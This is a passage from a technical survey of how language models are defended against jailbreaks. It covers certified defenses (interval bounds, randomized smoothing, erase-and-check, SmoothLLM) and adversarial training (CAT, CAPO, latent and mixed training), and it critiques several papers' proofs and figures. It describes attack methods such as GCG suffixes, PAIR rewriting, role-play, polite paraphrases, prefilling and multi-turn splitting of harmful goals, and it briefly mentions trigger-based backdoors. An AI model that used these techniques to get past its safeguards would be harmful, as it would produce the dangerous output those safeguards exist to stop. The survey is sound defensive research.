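A ball allows the embeddings to move but keeps their number and order. Many attacks on language models change one or both.

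An added suffix is the simplest case. The attacker keeps the harmful request and appends any m tokens they choose, so a prompt of n tokens becomes one of n + m. Moving the original n embeddings cannot produce the extra ones.

Paraphrases often change the length of a text too. Xhonneux and colleagues describe a model that others had trained against suffix attacks. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request, and the models Xhonneux and colleagues trained themselves showed a similar pattern. If each word is one token, adding "Could you please" moves every word of the original request three places along, so the two requests don't have the same token at any position.

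Neither the number of changed tokens nor the distance between embeddings ranks edits by how much they change a text's meaning. Translation can replace every token and preserve the meaning, while inserting "not" into "The film was good" is a one-token edit that reverses it. Replacing "do" with "did" in "How do bakers make sourdough?" changes only the tense. It alters one token and keeps the length the same, but the new embedding is still far outside the usual ball.

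One alternative is to build the perturbation set from actual paraphrases. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues took groups of five paraphrases and used all the weighted mixtures of each group as the set. They studied two attention heads, which are parts of the network that control how much each token draws on the others. Both heads looked completely stable within the ball of radius 0.002. But over the paraphrases, the verifier could confirm that the first head kept its main target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the group, and the second in 0% to 57%. Each set still covers only five written sentences and the mixtures between them.

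### Enlarging the ball until it holds synonyms

A large enough ε would bring synonyms into the ball. For each radius, the table gives the lowest cosine similarity to the original token that a second token can have and still be inside the ball, assuming their embeddings have equal norms.

| Radius, in norms | Lowest cosine inside | What happens at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | The setting for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini |
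| 0.30 | 0.955 | The largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues tried |
| 0.71 | 0.75 | Balls around tokens at right angles begin to touch |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | The ball reaches the zero vector |
| 1.34 | 0.10 | Typical unrelated tokens begin to enter |
| 1.48 | −0.10 | Nearly the whole vocabulary is inside |

A radius can be too large even if the ball around each token contains no unrelated words. At about 0.71 times the embedding norm, an attacker can move two typical unrelated tokens to the point halfway between them. Doing this at every position turns two unrelated prompts of the same length into the same input, so no model can give each prompt its own correct answer. Yet including a synonym whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.75 requires a radius at least this large. At a radius equal to the full norm, the attacker can erase the prompt by setting every embedding to zero.

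A model can lose its usefulness at smaller radii. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 norms, also varying a second setting. Versions trained with larger radii tended to be more robust but scored lower on a general knowledge test, and the most robust had no useful ability left. Even the largest radius, 0.3 norms, includes only tokens whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.955.

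The first tokens to enter a growing ball around a token's embedding are not necessarily its synonyms. *Probability Signature* (2025) shows that the tokens "/a", "/b" and "/c", none of which is a word, had very similar embeddings in a model trained on part of a large text collection. Their embeddings were similar because the same tokens usually followed them, most often an asterisk or a closing bracket. The embedding of "/e", which did not occur in the training data, was not similar to the others. A growing ball around "/a" would take in "/b" and "/c" early. Words with opposite meanings, such as "cheap" and "expensive", also occur in similar contexts, so Kuleshov and colleagues measured similarity with word vectors designed to capture synonymy rather than mere relatedness.

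Unrelated words also greatly outnumber synonyms. This is a problem for text-privacy methods that replace words at random to hide what someone wrote. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) examines a method in which the chance of choosing a replacement falls exponentially with its distance from the original word, and finds that it almost never chooses close neighbours. If one synonym is eight times as likely as any single unrelated word, and there are 30,000 unrelated words, the method picks the synonym about once in 3,750 replacements. The paper's remedy is to use each word's rank among the neighbours instead of its distance. A perturbation set could do the same by allowing the ten nearest tokens, however far away they are, but it would still allow "/b" as a replacement for "/a".

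### The ball as a training device

A certificate is only as useful as the set it covers, but a training attack can help even if it doesn't resemble a real one. On this view, it does not matter that the ball contains no other text, and researchers should choose ε by testing the trained model against text attacks.

Some evidence supports this. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses of Gemma versions under embedding attacks and under GCG. At that correlation, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a mathematical explanation of why such training can carry over to tokens.

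In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) looked for embedding perturbations that affect a model as much as word swaps do. They swapped up to 30 words in film reviews and up to 15 in news items, and measured how much the output of BERT, a text classifier, shifted. They then used PGD to find the smallest ball in which an embedding attack caused the same shift. For random swaps, a radius of 0.2 or less was enough in 90% of the matched cases for film reviews and 86% for news. For swaps chosen by the attack program TextFooler, it was enough in 55% and 52%. A version of BERT trained on embedding attacks was also more resistant to word swaps.

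The matching alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Embedding attacks are so powerful that some small ball will match the effect of most word swaps, and two changes that shift the output equally may not exploit the same weakness. Li and colleagues themselves caution that two kinds of perturbation with similar effects are not necessarily equal in nature.

Genetics allows a cleaner test because the set of harmless changes is known exactly. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters, and several groups can encode the same amino acid, so some swaps leave the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues used only such swaps to attack a recurrent network that recognizes mouse genes, and its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. Adversarial training with small embedding perturbations raised accuracy under attack to 33.9%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered sequences.

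Training on embedding attacks does not always help. *SecPO* deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its embedding attacks filled ten extra positions with continuous vectors, rather than only changing existing tokens, which imitates an attacker's freedom to insert tokens. The extra positions were scattered through the injected text, placed between sentences or added at the end. Attacks on models trained this way succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks.

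Training can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to continuous adversarial training. This further improves the results and takes a similar amount of time to training on embedding attacks alone.

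## Certificates for text and how far they reach

A certificate for text has to cover edits that an attacker can make, and a ball around token embeddings contains almost none of them. There are two main ways to prove robustness to such edits. A verifier can bound the network's output over a list of allowed word substitutions, or a defender can run the model on many randomly altered copies of the text, take a vote, and calculate how far a few edits could shift the vote.

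### Bounding the output over listed substitutions

In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues and, separately, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to text classifiers. For each word, the verifier finds the lowest and highest values of each embedding coordinate across the word and its listed substitutes. If a coordinate is 0.2 for the original word and 0.5 and −0.1 for its two substitutes, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The verifier then propagates the intervals for all the words through the network, as it would for pixels, so one calculation covers every combination of substitutes.

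IBP training lowers accuracy on text, as it does on images. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that it lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 81.7% on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. For an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.6%, and each epoch took nearly five minutes.

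Bouri and Saoud's own method takes 25 seconds per epoch on the same LSTM because it bounds slopes instead of outputs. A growth bound matrix M holds, for each output i and input number j, a limit on how steeply that output can change with that input anywhere in the allowed region. If each input number moves by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Suppose the output is the margin in favor of the correct label, the limits for two input numbers are 3 and 1, and a substitution changes those numbers by 0.1 and 0.2. The margin then changes by at most 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, so a clean margin of 0.8 stays positive and the prediction stays correct. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its input.

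*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalizes curvature, meaning how fast the slopes change. Its bound adds ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ||δₖ| to the sum above, where T limits the second derivatives. This term cannot tighten the certificate, although the paper describes the result as tighter. M already limits the slopes everywhere in the region, so the sum above is a valid bound on its own, and the curvature term is never negative. Replacing M in the formula with the actual slopes at the clean input could give a tighter bound.

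The 84.3% and 90.7% that the two papers call certified are accuracies under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of word swaps, so neither paper reports a certified accuracy. The bounds also cover only part of each classifier. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute them for the last reading step in each direction, so a proof about a whole text would have to chain bounds through every step and the final classification layer.

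A second problem with the 90.7% is that Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts the network already classified correctly. The table gives results for convolutional networks on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. The last row gives the S-GBT figures multiplied by clean accuracy, which makes them roughly comparable with the other results.

| Training | Clean, IMDB | Under PSO, IMDB | Clean, Yahoo | Under PSO, Yahoo |
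|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT, as reported | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |
| S-GBT, share of all texts | 79.4% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 57.4% |

The reported lead of 23.4 points on Yahoo becomes a deficit of about ten points. After the same correction, S-GBT scores lower than the plain growth bound matrix for both kinds of network, on both datasets and under all three attacks tested, though sometimes by less than a point.

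These networks are tiny. The settings in the S-GBT paper imply about 190,000 weights for the LSTM and about 460,000 for the convolutional network, not counting the word vectors. Bouri and Saoud also tested their method with BERT, which kept 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack on 500 film reviews, but they derive no growth bound for BERT's layers.

Both methods handle only edits that don't change the text's length. Bouri and Saoud add that most certified defenses unrealistically assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list.

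### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's weights and no synonym list. Suppose a text has 20 words and a classifier must label it positive or negative. The defender makes many copies, keeps four randomly chosen words in each, masks the other 16, and runs the classifier on every copy. The majority label is the answer. In this example, the classifier labels 90% of the copies positive.

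Now an attacker replaces one word. A copy that masks this word is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, so its vote cannot change. Each copy keeps four of the 20 words at random, so the replaced word appears in only 20% of copies. In the worst case all of these switch to "negative", which reduces the positive vote from 90% to 70%.

In general, if the text has n words, each copy keeps s of them and the attacker replaces d, the vote can shift by at most

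Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The label is safe as long as the vote minus Δ stays above one half.

| Words replaced | Largest shift in the vote | Lowest possible vote for "positive" | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | No |

The label is therefore certified to stay the same when an attacker replaces any two words with any other words. The proof fails for three replacements, although the label may still stay the same.

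The example treats 90% as the exact vote over all 4,845 possible choices of four words. In practice the defender samples some of these choices and uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the true share. If 900 of 1,000 sampled copies are classified as "positive", the lower end of a standard 95% interval is 88%, which still certifies two substitutions. With 90 of 100 it is 82%, which certifies only one, and with ten of ten it is 69%, which certifies none. Sampling also makes the certificate probabilistic, because the interval can miss the true share.

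Keeping more words makes each copy easier to classify but weakens the proof. If each copy keeps s of the n words, a replaced word appears in a share s/n of the copies, so a defender who keeps half the words or more cannot certify even one substitution. Four words out of 20 may be enough to recognize a film review as positive, but they rarely show what a user wants from a chatbot.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies per input. It first uses a language model to pick out the most informative words and discards the rest. Each copy keeps some of these words and replaces the others with synonyms instead of masks. *CluCERT* then groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group.

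The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 3.51 words on AG News, where the task is to name an article's topic. RanMASK, an earlier method that leaves the gaps masked, reached 1.24 and 2.78.

The bound from the worked example is proved, but CluCERT departs from the proof's conditions in several ways. The proof requires two copies to be identical whenever they keep none of the altered words. CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms that depend on the words they replace. If the attacker changes "good" to "dull", a copy that hides this position may contain "boring" instead of "fine", so its vote can change too. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing a word in the full text could change which words the language model keeps.

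Wang and colleagues make two further assumptions that can increase the reported radius without making the model more robust. First, they multiply the largest shift by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how often a vote changes when a copy contains an altered word. The proof holds with γ = 1, but they estimate a smaller value from the vote on the original text. Second, they assume that the grouping step raises the share of votes for the right label.

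The average certified radius on grade-school math problems was 1.16 words, but a stable answer is not always desirable there. The certificate covers any replacement word, including a different number. A model that gives the same answer when "three apples" becomes "five apples" is usually wrong on one of the two problems.

### Certificates against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Certificates for jailbreak defenses concern whether the system still refuses such requests rather than whether it gives the right label.

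Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the simplest proof. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version with up to d tokens deleted from the end, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The system therefore catches harmful requests with such suffixes at least as often as the filter catches the bare requests, a theorem restated in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). Kumar and colleagues' two filters gave certified accuracies of 92% and 99%.

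This proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the suffix. Covering suffixes of up to d tokens takes d + 1 filter calls per prompt, or 21 calls for 20 tokens. Each call could also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee depends on how well the filter recognizes harmful requests, and this version covers only text added at the end of the prompt.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in the same year, relies on machine-made suffixes being fragile. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, answers every copy, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its certificate assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Under that assumption, the probability that a majority of copies are safe can be calculated by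 counting.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell steadily as they changed more characters but did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed, and it levels off at 1.3%. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

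In the paper's example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy. The attack's success rate falls below ε = 5% when at least k = 6 suffix characters change. This happens in about 98% of copies, so each copy is safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. By the paper's formula, ten copies then give a defense rate above 99.9%, which exceeds the example's 95% target.

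That calculation treats ε as a property of each suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix still works after 5% of changes, or that one suffix in 20 still works after almost any change. In the second case, no number of copies stops that suffix, and the defense rate stays at about 95%. The revised certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, so it estimates performance against attacks like those already measured. The defense requires generating ten full answers per query.

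Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. The system scrambles characters or words in each copy, then rewrites the copy as fluent text, for example by paraphrasing or summarizing it, before the model answers. Their theorem applies to any such vote. If the model refuses each of N copies with a probability of at least

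½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ),

then at least half of the copies produce refusals with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With ten copies and a target of 95%, the model has to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. With the paper's light setting of two copies, the formula asks for more than 100%, so the theorem gives no such guarantee.

The theorem does not establish whether the model reaches the 89% refusal rate. Lin and colleagues argue that it will if the scrambling is strong enough. Their argument uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change, but an upper limit on change cannot show that refusals increase. In their tests on Vicuna, the defense cut the success rate of GCG, the suffix attack, from 95.2% to zero. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which writes fluent prompts, success only fell from 80% to 38%. The model must have fallen short of 89% on some of these prompts, because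 at most about 5% would have succeeded if it had refused copies of every prompt at that rate. The standard setting rewrites and answers ten copies of each query, then answers the original prompt if the vote is to accept. This takes 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest certified radii for a jailbreak defense, averaging 14.6 tokens, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, fine-tunes Llama 3 8B to judge requests from incomplete text, then hides random tokens of the user's message while leaving the system's own instructions intact. With 70% of the tokens kept, the defense lowered GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% and benign accuracy from 96.5% to 94.1%.

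The measured fall in attack success may well be real, but the proof does not establish the radius. If ρ is the probability that a copy contains none of the altered tokens, the theorem as printed requires the leading answer's share of the vote to exceed the other's by more than 1 − 2ρ. The proof derives a stricter condition, a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), which matches the worked example. When 70% of the tokens are kept and one token is altered, ρ is 0.3. The printed condition then requires a lead of more than 0.4, and the derived one requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

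A simple example shows that the stricter condition is the right one. Suppose the model refuses every copy except those that contain a certain trigger token. The original prompt gets a unanimous vote to refuse. If one of its tokens is replaced with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain the trigger and the vote flips.

The method therefore certifies nothing at its recommended setting or when it keeps 50% of the tokens. When it keeps 30%, it can certify one altered token, while the paper reports an average of 22.5. Even the lenient printed condition does not explain the 14.6, because it allows at most seven altered tokens with 70% of the tokens kept, 100,000 unanimous votes and the paper's confidence level.

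The proof also compares prompts of equal length, position by position, so it does not cover appended suffixes like those in the GCG tests. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies to compute each certificate, though the reported response time of 1.95 seconds suggests that ordinary use takes far fewer. The utility figure is also uncertain, because the paper describes benign accuracy as a score on the MMLU knowledge test but elsewhere gives an MMLU score of 67.9% at the same setting.

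### An audit with attacks written in plain language

Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules or wrap the request in a story, with no strange suffix to delete or scramble. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested five defenses on these single prompts and a sixth on longer conversations.

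The single-prompt tests covered SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and three other defenses. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in, semantic smoothing votes over paraphrases, and a perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defense, so the average depends mostly on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

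| Defense | Mean attack success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

No defense lowered the average by more than 2.7 points. For erase-and-check, the success rate was the same whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. One would expect this if the harmful request runs through the whole text.

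Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses can make models less safe, citing the rise in Phi-4's attack success rate from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The evidence for this is weaker, because differences of about ten points can evidently arise between runs. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter only block prompts, so they cannot make an attack succeed. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 under erase-and-check and from 0% to 5% for Gemma 4 under the filter. Phi-4's increase of 14 points is only slightly larger. It was also the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the audit did not adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

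The sixth defense monitors a conversation and raises an alarm when evidence of harm builds up. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. The attacks succeeded in 42% of the conversations. The monitor flagged only 12% of those, compared with 15% of the rest. Its published description does not specify how to add up the evidence, so this result partly reflects the rule the auditors chose.

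The defenders' best reply is that none of this refutes a theorem. SmoothLLM's certificate covers fragile suffixes, and erase-and-check's covers short ones. The perplexity filter's inventors had already said that it fails on prompts written by people. Pratap and colleagues accept this point and describe the monitor's guarantee as "inapplicable rather than violated". They also credit the certified defenses with stating conditions that an operator can check in advance. These defenses can also weaken some fluent attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, from 98% to 52%.

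The reply defends the mathematics, but it does not help an operator who cannot choose the attack. Under erase-and-check, for example, a role-play prompt with nothing appended is a harmful request with an empty suffix, so the theorem still applies. But it guarantees only that the system catches such prompts at least as often as the safety filter would without erasing.

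## Adversarially training a large language model

Adversarial training, unlike erase-and-check and the voting defenses, changes the model itself. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests in more of the forms an attacker might use. It gives no proof of robustness for any text, but the trained model runs only once per query, with the usual amount of compute.

### One step of training

The method needs two datasets. Each entry in the first has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer, while the second contains ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defenses, and gave all of them the same safe answer, "Sorry, I can't do that." Seven of every eight training examples were ordinary conversations.

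For a harmful request, one step of training on embedding attacks runs as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of each token in the request, and start with a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability with respect to the embeddings, and move each token's perturbation a short distance along it.
3. Shrink any token's perturbation that is longer than ε back to length ε.
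4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Hold δ fixed, compute the training loss and update the weights.

The loss in step 5 has three terms. Write e for the request's embeddings, s for the safe answer, h for the harmful answer, and a for the reply to an ordinary prompt u. With the weights that Xhonneux and colleagues used, the loss is

L = −½ ln p(s | e + δ) + ½ ln p(h | e + δ) − ln p(a | u).

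The first term is small when the model gives the safe answer despite the attack. The second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the third is the usual training loss on conversations. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced this combination in 2024 for R2D2, and found that without the third term, the model could end up refusing every prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. R2D2 attacks the text itself, using GCG to search for suffixes, and updates them only every few training steps because the search is slow.

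The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the term as much as reducing that probability from 50% to 0.05%, although only the second reduction makes a practical difference. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss while the model gets worse at ordinary conversation. R2D2 avoids this by using −ln(1 − p), which is almost zero once p is small. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

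They kept ln p and added cut-offs, below which a term should have almost no further effect on the weights. The usual cut-offs are 0.5 for −ln p(s) and −5 for ln p(h), which correspond to probabilities of about 61% for the safe answer and 0.7% for the harmful one, or for each token if the loss averages over tokens. The printed formula flattens the loss above the cut-off instead of below it, which is probably a mistake because it would defeat the purpose of the cut-off.

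The best cut-offs depend on the model. Fu and Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. For Vicuna, this win rate fell from 77% to 24% after training with the original cut-offs, but only to 37% with looser cut-offs of 1 and −3. The looser cut-offs gave higher win rates for four of the six models tested.

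### Aiming at a particular answer

An attack on an image classifier only has to make the correct label less likely, because every other label is a mistake. For a chatbot, the attacker instead picks a particular harmful answer and tries to make it more likely, because making "Sorry, I can't do that" less likely could just produce a differently worded refusal or gibberish.

The alteration also doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning. An altered picture of a pig must still show a pig, or the label "pig" would be wrong. But a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A perturbed request can therefore be a useful training example even if nobody can understand it.

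Giving the attack a target weakens the argument from Danskin's theorem. In image training, the attack and the weight update use the same loss, so a perfect attack finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss the update reduces. Here the attack maximizes only the second term. Another perturbation might make the safe answer much less likely without making this harmful answer more likely, and the attack does not search for such perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack against the safe answer but left this for future work because of the extra computation.

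### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues call their version of the three-part method CAT, for continuous adversarial training. Every attack takes ten steps within an ℓ2 ball with a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding norm, although the paper's appendix lists 0.3 for the Gemma and Phi-3-Mini models trained with CAT.

CAT freezes the original weights and trains only low-rank adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64, the rank Fu and Wang used in attention layers, has about 524,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

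A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model, p₀, on the unaltered request:

m = ln [ p(s | e + δ) / p₀(s | e) ] − ln [ p(h | e + δ) / p₀(h | e) ].

The loss is (m − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2. If the original model makes the safe answer ten times as likely as the harmful one, CAPO trains the model to make it about 74 times as likely under attack, because e² is about 7.4. A larger ratio raises the loss, so training doesn't keep making the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues could therefore also omit cut-offs. They also tried attacking the original model's input, but this made training unstable.

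The table shows how often the suffix attack GCG and the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded before and after training, on 40 harmful requests.

| Model and method | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
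| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Training on embeddings clearly made every model more robust to suffixes, although no suffix appeared in training. The results for rewritten requests are less consistent. CAT did not improve robustness to PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and improved it only slightly on Mistral.

A control experiment shows that the improvement comes from the attacks used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same preference loss as CAPO but without perturbing the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40, compared with 52.5 points when training included attacks. For Phi-3-Mini, trained the same way, it rose by one request.

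Training Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step of length ε lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points. The run showed no sign of the sudden collapse that affects one-step training on images, but it covered only one model and one attack.

The comparison with R2D2 is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with CAT and on 40% against the R2D2 version. But their results table gives 60% for R2D2 and labels the model with 10% as CAPO. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retested the released models in *MIXAT* and found the reverse order, with PAIR succeeding on 42.5% of requests against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. For CAT, that is 17 of 40 requests instead of four. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two teams probably set up the attack or chose the requests differently.

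The 0.99 correlation between losses under embedding attacks and under GCG comes entirely from versions of Gemma trained with CAPO that differ only in ε and β, and it seems to rest on four data points. The correlation suggests that an embedding attack can help choose settings for that model, but not that the same relationship would hold across model families or training methods.

### Attacking hidden states

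Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, instead of its embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that later layers represent text more abstractly, so an attack there may activate a harmful behavior more directly. Training against that attack may also remove more of the mechanisms that produce the behavior.

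Their attack uses PGD at four layers spread evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B), with a separate ℓ2 limit at each. It changes only the hidden states at the prompt's positions, because the attack and the weight update use different answers. The attack's loss is the training loss with the harmful and safe answers swapped, so the attack makes the harmful answer more likely and the safe one less likely. This makes the attack's loss closer to the training loss than it is in CAT.

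Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on refusals, with and without attacks on both its embeddings and its hidden states. Adding the attacks reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. It reduced the success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, from 13.5% to 6.8%. The two kinds of attack were added together, so these results don't show how much each one helped. On Llama 2, they also tested embedding attacks alone, and the combination was the most robust on average.

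Earlier work on latent adversarial training used untargeted attacks, which only make the desired answer less likely. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, untargeted training matched targeted training against some attacks and did much worse against others. They also used targeted training to remove backdoors, harmful behaviors set off by a hidden trigger, without knowing the trigger.

Replications have had mixed success. Dékány and colleagues confirmed that the released Llama 3 model was fairly robust but could not reproduce its robustness with the public code. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used latent adversarial training as a baseline on four models with two to nine billion parameters. On three of them, it scored higher on safety than the paper's own method, which adjusts a model's internal features while it runs.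 But with the paper's method, an operator can later adjust the balance between safety and usefulness, which latent adversarial training fixes in the weights. Latent adversarial training also had the advantage of about twice as much training data.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack aimed at a fixed harmful answer repeatedly exposes the model to similar failures, whereas real jailbreaks draw out harmful material as role-play, computer code or text in another language. Their attack has no target answer and learns several directions at once. It adds each direction to the hidden states at an early layer and measures the average shift this causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests.

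The attack then maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix of these shifts, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in its main directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so maximizing the norm favors shifts that are large and different from each other. Training teaches the model to refuse under all of them, and a further term keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

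In tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report that the attack produced more varied harmful output and that the models were more robust after training. The attack's objective rewards any large and consistent change in how the model processes harmful requests, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are harmful. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular direction produces harmful answers.

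### Starting from a paraphrase

An embedding ball cannot contain a paraphrase with a different number of tokens. Dékány and colleagues address this weakness with MixAT, which rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then runs the embedding attack around the rewritten version. By default, MixAT does this for half of the batches and attacks the original request in the other half. The three-part loss stays the same.

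Dékány and colleagues also tested a version that trained on paraphrases and embedding attacks separately, and it was generally less robust. They attribute the difference to the combined attack covering more of the space around a request. By cosine similarity, the combined attack's inputs were the least like the original request and closer to GCG's.

Adversarial training also needs new attacks as the model changes, because a fixed set exploits only the weaknesses the model had at the start. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks before adversarial training began, the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

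Models trained with MixAT remain most vulnerable to optimized suffixes. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples reduces this vulnerability, but training then takes several times as much compute. Dékány and colleagues also applied MixAT to Qwen2.5-32B, which, at 32 billion parameters, is the largest model in these tests of embedding and hidden-state training. Xhonneux and colleagues had left models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work because they lacked the computing power.

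### Why embedding attacks might protect against text attacks

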